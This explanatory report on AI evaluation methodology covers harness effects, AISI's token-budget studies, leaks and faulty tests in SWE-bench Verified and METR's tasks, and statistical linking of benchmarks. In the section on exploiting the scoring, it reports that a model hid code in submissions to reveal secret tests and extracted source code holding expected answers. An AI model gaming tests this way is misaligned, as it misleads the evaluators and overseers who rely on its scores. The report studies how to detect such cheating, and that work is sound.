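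In the same data, after controlling for cost and benchmark, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. That result is specific to the harnesses on the leaderboard. Most of them ran on a single benchmark, and the comparisons mostly used one general-purpose harness as the baseline, so a stronger baseline would have made the harness look less important. Gundlach and colleagues also had too little data over time to tell whether harness effects are growing. Their study therefore shows that the constant-gap condition can fail between models, but it doesn't establish how often the condition fails between generations.

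Like OpenAI and Epoch AI, they would test maximum capability separately, by taking each model's best result from several harnesses. They would use a fixed harness to predict performance in ordinary use, provided it is the one people will actually use.

The best common harness for projecting a trend is the one that falls short of each model's best result by a similar amount, even if another harness scores higher. On the corrected CORE-Bench tasks, CORE-Agent fell short by 8 points for Opus 4.5, 0 for Opus 4.6 and 44 for GPT-5.4. OpenCode fell short by 8, 18 and 13 points, using the result at the same reasoning setting for GPT-5.4. These figures are rough because there were only 39 tasks, but they favour OpenCode clearly enough for comparing these models. An evaluator with results only for the two Claude models would have had no reason to prefer OpenCode, so the check should be repeated whenever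 a new model arrives and should include models from more than one developer.

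## The UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets

A trend can mislead even when every model runs in the same harness, because the harness stops each run after a set number of tokens. A limit that older models rarely reached may cut newer ones off while they are still making progress. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested models with much larger token budgets than usual. With these budgets, the best models looked more capable and seemed to be improving faster.

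AISI had good reason to use a small token budget in its own series on cyber capability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. Without the limit, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon at 80% success, which the series tracks, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 8 months.

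### How AISI varied the budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks in one ReAct harness. The models were three successive versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers let them use more computing in three ways:

- Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting text the model read as well as text it wrote.
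- The harness used compaction once the record of a run exceeded 130,000 tokens.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the harness had saved it.

Each model made five runs per task under each of the two feedback rules. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations usually allow and the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tested:

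| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

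The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. Similarly, METR found that quadrupling an 8-million-token budget barely changed the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models gained almost nothing from a budget hundreds of times larger than usual. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

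Cybersecurity tasks usually allow such checks. McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 short hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 59% on such attacks when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

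The scoring in the main experiment favours long runs. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Their curves can therefore rise with the budget but never fall, although other studies have found that longer runs sometimes make results worse. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also depended on feedback. It was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it was not. This feedback is realistic for cyber tasks, because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but someone asking an expert question has no such check.

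### Why a fixed budget holds newer models back most

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller token budgets than most of their successors. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI's study with the security company Irregular, reports a similar difference on cyber tasks. Models released in November 2025 made better use of large budgets than earlier ones did, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

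The FrontierMath evidence is thin. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as still rising if the last doubling of the budget added at least 0.3 percentage points, or about one point per tenfold increase. They used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and each curve comes from 60 runs. A single success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points, so one lucky run could make a model that has levelled off appear to be still improving.

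The pattern also varies between benchmarks. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the largest budget. On The Last Ones, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, probably because it could get no further. The newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

Longer tasks need more tokens, which is one reason to expect newer models to lose more. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any model had needed on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. It fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise more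 steeply than the fitted law, so they are only a rough guide to setting a budget.

On those figures, a limit of 2.5 million tokens starts to constrain models on tasks that take people about an hour. The limit has little effect when models fail most hour-long tasks anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at that limit. Once models can do tasks that take people several hours, the limit causes some of their failures. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

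Training may also play a part. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 stopped improving once they used about as much computing on a task as they ever had in training, whereas some recent models keep improving well beyond that point. If so, a budget large enough for o1 would be too small for its successors. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because they do not know how much computing developers use on each training task.

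*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers some evidence on the other side, finding diminishing returns and eventual plateaus among models from every release period. But it also finds that models trained with more compute gain more from each token on long, hard tasks. If those models plateau at a higher score and a larger budget, a small fixed budget will still understate progress.

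### How the date of a threshold crossing moves

Suppose an evaluator tests two models released six months apart. These are invented time horizons:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Newer model | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Growth in six months | 2× | 4× |

A safety policy calls for stronger precautions once the horizon reaches 16 hours. With the small budget, the horizon doubles every six months and is four doublings short of that threshold, so the evaluator forecasts a crossing 24 months after the newer model's release. With the large budget, it doubles every three months and is two doublings short, so the forecast is six months after release.

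The evaluator needs to test both models at both budgets, as in a bridge study. Retesting only the newer model with the large budget would still give a wrong forecast. If the evaluator starts from the newer model's 4-hour horizon but keeps the old doubling time, the forecast is 12 months, which is twice as long as it should be. If they compare those 4 hours with the older model's 30 minutes, the horizon seems to double every two months and the forecast is four months, which is too short.

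AISI found a similar effect. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifted one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year became about 60% steeper, and the doubling time fell from 67–91 days to 40–50 days, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate...* (2026).

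If the threshold were 40 hours, the small-budget trend would reach it in about 10 to 13 months and the large-budget trend in 2 to 2.5 months. Most of this difference comes from the large-budget trend's higher starting point of 14 hours. Starting from there, even the small-budget trend would reach 40 hours in 3.5 to 4.5 months. The difference in slope would matter more for a more distant threshold.

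The old budget of 2.5 million tokens hid only part of the acceleration. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is about 143 days, much longer than the 67–91 days it found at the same budget for models of the past year.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's cyber suite took people 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure extrapolates beyond its longest task. AISI fitted the horizons with a penalised formula, which gives a finite estimate even when a model fails almost no tasks, but that estimate depends heavily on the penalty. METR's correction in March 2026 showed how much such a choice can matter near the end of a task set.

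In a separate study, the safety research firm Lyptus Research also estimated a longer horizon with a larger token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex's estimated 50% horizon on hacking tasks was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Some comparisons between models hold when the token budget grows. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Opus 4.6 was still the closest match to GLM-5.2 when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

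### Performance as a curve

AISI recommends reporting a model's success rate at every token budget up to a large maximum. Only the budget varies, while the harness, tasks and scoring stay fixed. An evaluator does not need a separate test for each budget, because a run that succeeds after 8 million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million and a success at 10 million. One set of long runs can continue an older series of results at 2.5 million tokens and show how many successes that series misses. This assumes that a model works the same way whatever its budget, which may not hold if the harness shows it how many tokens remain.

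METR (2026) points out in a note on metrics of model ability that a single token budget is enough when performance levels off early. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its budget grows. These budgets need rechecking for each generation of models, since a newer model's performance may level off at a larger budget.

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI treats a score that is still rising with the token budget as a lower bound, and asks outside evaluators to report turns, tokens, retries, time and cost. Few published evaluations report these details. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported scores on the study's five main benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

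A model's score can also depend on how its token budget is divided. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Always using short runs would therefore make older models look stronger relative to newer ones, and progress look slower.

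A single run is affordable even with a large token budget. With a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. But AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each gain costs twice as much as the last. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026).

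Evaluators can save money by no longer repeating tasks once the results are precise enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested this on evaluations with 200 tasks and ten planned runs of each. Stopping early removed between 57% and 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. The method is more conservative about stopping when success rates are close to zero, where a rare success matters most for safety. It does not shorten difficult runs.

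AISI is also developing ways to predict results at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. GLM-5.2's results on The Last Ones show how such predictions could fail. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled, so a forecast based on the early steps would have overestimated its performance.

### Tokens, money or time

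The same number of tokens costs far more with some models than with others. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Opus run, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the attack.

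A budget fixed in money better reflects what an attacker can afford, but it mixes progress in models with falling prices. In an illustration AISI uses, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If its success rate rises by the same amount each time the tokens double, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the price per token then halves, the money that bought 50 million tokens buys 100 million, and the score rises to about 35% although the model has not changed. That increase belongs in an estimate of the threat but not in a measure of how much models have improved.

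Time limits have a different weakness, because a model can do more work in the same time if its developer's servers respond faster. TerminalBench, for example, normally limits each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours. A time limit makes sense when speed is part of the threat, such as when defenders are likely to notice an attack within an hour.

OpenAI recommends also reporting the expected cost per success, because a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry cheaply. In AISI's illustration, runs of 2 million tokens with a 5% success rate use 40 million tokens per success, while runs of 50 million tokens with a 30% success rate use up to 167 million. Many short attempts would then be cheaper, but only if the model has a 5% chance on the task the attacker cares about. If it always solves the same one task in twenty and never solves the others, retrying doesn't help,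 so evaluators need to report results for each task.

A forum post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost to do the same task. A limit set this way grows with the work, whereas a single limit for all tasks is generous for short ones and strict for long ones. If an expert costs $100 an hour, The Last Ones would cost about $2,000 in human labour, so an $85 run costs about 4% as much. This fraction is useful for judging whether an attack is economical, but it changes with wages and token prices even when the model stays the same.

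Tokens are the most practical quantity to hold fixed when tracking a trend across model generations, because price changes do not affect them. An evaluator who also records the price and duration of each run can later redraw the curve in dollars or hours, and can recalculate old results at current prices without rerunning the models.

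## SWE-bench Verified and anchor tasks that leak

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems Epoch AI used to measure the effect of changing the harness, is close to an ideal fixed benchmark. Its tasks have hardly changed since 2024, and evaluators have run dozens of models on them in one simple harness. But in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, because models had seen some of the answers in training and many of the tests were faulty.

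### A test built from real repairs

Each task comes from a repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone reported a problem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the project later accepted a change that fixed it. The model gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs one set of tests that failed on the old code, to check that the fix works, and another set that passed on the old code, to check that they still pass. The model isn't shown the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

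The original SWE-bench of 2023 had 2,294 such tasks, many of them unclear or unfairly scored. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. OpenAI wanted the benchmark partly for its safety policy. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the policy's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

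The benchmark's maintainers run a series in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, a minimal command-line harness of about 100 lines of Python. They fix bugs and clarify the prompt but do not tune the harness to raise scores. However, version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for calling tools, and the maintainers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

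Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, used mini-SWE-agent for 84 of its 88 entries. These are some of its results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 15 |

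The models certainly improved over this period, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores comes from better programming and how much from familiarity with these 500 tasks.

### What OpenAI's audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures on the benchmark were due to the models or the tasks, after the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

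The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%:

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected fixes that worked. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not ask for. One original repair had fixed three problems at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
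- The other 7 tasks had various faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500, well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, yet 16 models on Vals AI's leaderboard did. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so if Vals AI used the same tests, it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some faults were probably less serious than OpenAI thought, since a model can sometimes guess a function's name from the project's conventions. Models may also have known details that the tasks did not give them.

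OpenAI had already seen signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Contamination means that a model's training data include test tasks or their solutions. To look for it, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution and 15 turns to vary its approach. A second model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained, and in the strongest cases another check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

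Some of the examples OpenAI published are more convincing than others. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines. They are in the code given to any model attempting the task, so remembering them is no advantage. OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen in training, but does not estimate how much this raises scores.

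Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the claim that public data invalidate the benchmark. Press (2026) points out that models scored close to 0% at first, which shows that they had not memorised the answers. The fixes were already public in 2023, so having them online was not enough for the models of that time to score well. But later models may have trained on copies of the benchmark itself, which pair each task with its solution.

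OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. By the time it audited SWE-Bench Pro as well, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the faults are weak tests, which raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers found this problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and an automated review found it in 4.1%.

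### Three ways an unchanged task drifts

Suppose leaked solutions raise one model's measured ability by L₁ and its successor's by L₂. Measured growth then exceeds true growth by L₂ − L₁, so a leak that helps both models equally does not distort the trend. But leaks tend to grow. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) observes that later models can only have had more of the tasks in their training data than earlier ones. Unless developers filter the tasks out, the measured trend will be too steep until the leak stops growing.

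A developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks similar to the test's, without using the test's own tasks. In a note for METR, Kwa argues that any task a program can score can also be used for reinforcement learning, and developers train heavily on such tasks. This training does make the model better at tasks of this kind, but the trend in scores then overstates how fast its wider ability is improving, including at work that no program can score. The bias may be smaller for a cyberattack threshold than for one that concerns open-ended research, because a program can often check whether a cyberattack has worked.

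**Exploiting the scoring.** Models can also learn to get credit without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

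| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | |

If horizons double every 131 days, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 20 months of progress. For GPT-5.4, the choice had changed the horizon by a factor of only about two.

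Counting cheating as success makes the trend too steep if newer models cheat more. Counting it as failure can make the trend too flat, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model. METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so the same harness may lead to more cheating in one generation than in another.

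METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but if evaluators use the trend to interpret a doubtful new result, they cannot use that result to detect a break in the trend.

Faulty tests can distort a trend in both directions. At first they hold scores down because they reject correct fixes. Once models have learned the hidden details, they start passing the same tasks, and the sudden rise in scores looks like progress.

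### Why a drift check misses a common leak

The drift check used in school testing works well if one solution leaks. But it misses a leak that helps equally on every anchor, just as it misses a new booklet that makes every question harder. Suppose a new model's true gain is 0.3 and leaked solutions make every anchor 0.7 easier for it. Every anchor then shifts by 1.0, none stands out, and the analyst reports a gain of 1.0.

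Analyzing these answers alone cannot reveal the mistake, because θ − b rises by 1.0 whether the model improves by 1.0 or the model improves by 0.3 and the tasks become 0.7 easier.

If most of the anchors have leaked, the check can make the error worse. Suppose seven of ten anchors have leaked and shift by 1.0, while the other three are still secret and shift by the true 0.3. The median shift is 1.0, so the three sound anchors look like the faulty ones. The estimated gain is 0.79 with all ten anchors. If the analyst drops the three "outliers", the estimate rises to 1.0 and the linking error falls to zero.

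METR's scale has a similar weakness. Human times do not change when a solution leaks, so the leak's whole effect appears as a longer model horizon. If the log-odds of success fall by β = 0.7 with each doubling of task length, a leak that raises them by 0.7 on every task doubles the measured horizon.

### Public solutions in METR's tasks

Some critics think METR's own trend has this problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin examined HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks. Witkin could confirm 35 of the task families in the original time-horizon study. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Witkin argues that leaks do not cancel out of the trend, as an error common to all tasks might, because they raise scores on only some tasks. METR did not comment before the article appeared.

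METR had faced a similar criticism in May 2025, when abstractapplic, who had contributed one task to HCAST, recalculated the trend using only private tasks. METR's Kwa replied that, of 91 tasks, 35 had public solutions, 22 were public without solutions, 2 were partly private and 32 were fully private. These figures support Witkin's later estimate of the risk.

Kwa's defence was that using only the 32 private tasks makes the error bars about 2.3 times wider. Models before GPT-4 fail all 32, so the trend covers two years instead of six, which widens the error bars by a further factor of three. When Kwa added back METR's very short private tasks and its machine learning tasks, horizons doubled about every 8 months, compared with 7 in the main study. When abstractapplic included the short tasks, the effect was also much smaller than at first, delaying the forecast for month-long tasks by about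 half a year. Leaks therefore do not seem to have created the long trend, but there were too few private tasks to rule out a moderate effect.

The current version of METR's suite offers a better test. METR counts 28 of its 157 HCAST tasks (18%) as public. Removing all the suite's public tasks made little difference to most models' 50% horizons; the exception was Claude Opus 4.6. This is the strongest evidence in METR's favour, though many recent models' 80% horizons fell somewhat.

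METR may be using a narrower definition of "public" than before. All the tasks it now counts as public come from listings that ask developers not to train on them, whereas the earlier labels covered any task with a solution somewhere online. If some tasks with online solutions now count as private, the comparison understates the effect of leaks. Even the label "fully private" depends on what METR knows. As abstractapplic points out, if a contributor had reused a task's ideas elsewhere, METR would have had little chance of finding out.

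### Defences and what they miss

Keeping anchor tasks private is the most direct defence against leaked solutions. METR runs open-weight models on its private tasks only through hosting companies that keep no data. For tasks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. Canary strings are unique markers that let developers find the files and remove them from training data, so they help only if developers look for them.

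Keeping tasks private doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones, and private tasks can have scoring errors as easily as public ones.

An evaluator can detect a leak that has already happened by writing new tasks of the same kind, keeping them private, and matching them to the old ones by how long they take people. For example, 261 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks take people between 15 minutes and an hour. GPT-5 solved 65% of these and Claude Opus 5 solved 97%. An evaluator could write new repair tasks of that length and see whether Opus 5 still does about as well.

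The comparison is much more informative if it includes an older model, as in this invented example:

| | Old public tasks | New private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 40% |
| Newer model | 80% | 60% |
| Growth in log-odds | 1.79 | 0.81 |

With only the newer model's scores, the evaluator could not rule out that the new tasks were harder, because tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for models. The older model scored the same on both sets, which makes that explanation unlikely, provided it had not seen either set. If the new tasks are no harder, more than half of the newer model's apparent growth on the old tasks comes from familiarity with them.

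Training on similar tasks raises scores on both the original benchmark and fresh tasks of the same kind, so comparing the two cannot reveal its effect. To detect it, an evaluator needs work that developers cannot easily turn into training exercises. OpenAI's GDPval is one attempt. Experts write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results, which costs far more than running a test program.

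Transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, are the best evidence of exploited scoring. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. This process lets METR distinguish an 11-hour horizon from a 270-hour one, but the reviewers have to decide what counts as cheating and may miss exploits subtler than the ones they know.

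Submitted answers can reveal memorised solutions too. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a model compare each SWE-bench fix with the original and estimate the probability that the fix was memorised. The model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. *Section 6*, a summary of the same report's capabilities chapter, notes that Mythos Preview's results stayed strong however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect answers. Such a filter catches copied code more easily than a fix for which the model remembered one hidden function name and wrote the rest itself.

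Tasks with incorrect reference answers can help detect memorisation. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used an item response model to find mislabelled questions in seven benchmarks. One model, built to rate other models' answers, matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think it had either trained on the benchmarks' data or overfitted to them. Faulty software tasks are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model can pass a badly written test with a good guess.

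All these defences make the results harder for outsiders to check if the tasks stay secret. Anyone can inspect the faults in SWE-bench Verified and judge OpenAI's examples, but with private anchors, outsiders have to trust the evaluator's reviews. Access to unreleased models can add restrictions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

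An evaluator can reduce this drawback by publishing each model's result on every task, letting a second organisation inspect the private tasks, and releasing those tasks once they are retired. Outsiders can then find faults in the retired tasks and correct the old trend, but by then developers may have already used that trend to decide when to strengthen their precautions.

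## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

When tasks leak or become too easy, evaluators replace them. They then have to compare models tested on the new tasks with models tested only on the old ones. School testing programmes make this kind of comparison by including some of the same questions in different tests, and two projects have applied similar statistics to hundreds of language models. One keeps the difficulty estimates for old questions fixed and estimates the difficulty of new questions on the same scale. The other uses models tested on several benchmarks to put whole benchmarks on one scale.

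### Freezing the values of old questions

Testing specialists call the first approach fixed parameter calibration. It was already standard in school testing when, in April 2026, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, introduced it to the evaluation of language models. It works as follows:

1. A group of reference models answers every question in a base dataset, and a program fits an item response model to the answers.
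2. The program sorts the questions into clusters with similar statistical values and picks the most typical question in each cluster as an anchor.
3. It freezes the anchors' values.
4. When a new dataset arrives, models that have answered the anchors answer the new questions too. The program estimates the new questions' values while the old anchors stay frozen, which puts the new questions on the old scale. It then picks and freezes anchors from the new dataset.
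5. A new model answers only the anchors. The program finds the ability that makes those answers most likely and uses it to predict the model's score on the full datasets.

The item response model here allows for several abilities at once:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)))

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a measures how much the question draws on that ability, and d measures how easy the question is. With a single ability and d = −ab, this is the formula used in school testing.

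Frozen anchors keep old models' scores fixed as the suite grows. The usual alternative, concurrent calibration, re-estimates every question and every model with each addition. This takes more computation each time and changes old models' scores, so published trends change too.

Habba and colleagues tested the method on two suites. One had 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The other had 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were on average within 2 to 3 percentage points of the scores on the full datasets. The predicted and true orders of the models had a rank correlation of at least 0.9, where 1 means an identical order.

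A simpler method does nearly as well. The table compares the rank correlations from fixed parameter calibration with those from picking questions at random and averaging the results:

| Questions per dataset | Leaderboard, random | Leaderboard, fixed calibration | MMLU, random | MMLU, fixed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 50 | | | 0.91 | 0.90 |
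| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | | |

The statistics help most when there are few questions. The 0.98 for MMLU is less impressive than it looks, because some subjects, such as abstract algebra, have only 100 questions, so the sample for those subjects is the whole test.

An average error of 2.5 points is small for a single score, but the error is larger when comparing two models. If the two models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is about 9 points. One model could easily improve on the last by less than that.

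Freezing an anchor's difficulty value causes an error that is easy to miss if the anchor's real difficulty later changes. Suppose solutions to the anchors leak, and models with a true ability of 1.0 now appear to have 1.5. They solve half of a new, secret benchmark, so the program gives that benchmark a difficulty of 1.5 when it should be 1.0. A later model with a true ability of 2.0 solves 73% of the new benchmark and receives a score of 2.5. The extra half unit stays in the scale even if the evaluator retires the leaked anchors.

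### Whether the method would work for agents

All of these datasets consist of short questions, so the results may not carry over to models that work for hours in a harness. A task's frozen difficulty applies to one protocol, so an evaluator who changes the harness has to recalibrate the agent tasks.

There are also far fewer agents to calibrate with. On the leaderboard datasets, errors were unstable with 25 reference models and became stable only with about 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI systems when they reanalysed METR's data, and METR itself reran only 14 models on its new suite. There are fewer tasks too. A hundred anchors are less than 1% of MMLU but 44% of METR's 228 tasks, so anchors would save METR much less work.

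Step 5 treats each answer as separate evidence about the model's ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and found that some answers remain linked even after accounting for the model's ability. A hundred anchors therefore carry less information than a hundred independent questions would.

Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order. An early warning system has to handle benchmarks that get harder as models get stronger, and the experiment doesn't show how the scale holds up under those conditions.

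When Habba and colleagues chose the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, the errors rose substantially because those questions covered a narrow part of the scale. The same probably applies to agents, so their anchor tasks need to cover the whole range of difficulty. An evaluator watching a capability threshold therefore needs to keep some tasks that hardly any current model can do.

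### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second project treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and Epoch AI publishes the continuing results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method uses the item response formula, with a model's average score on a benchmark in place of its chance of solving one task. A program estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope using only published scores, not release dates or computing power.

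The first version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlap makes up for the gaps. Take three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

- The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
- A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. It is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart.
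- The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark and 4 units above the old model.

The old and new models share no test, so the comparison depends entirely on the middle model. This is common-person linking, with dozens of middle models instead of the one in the example.

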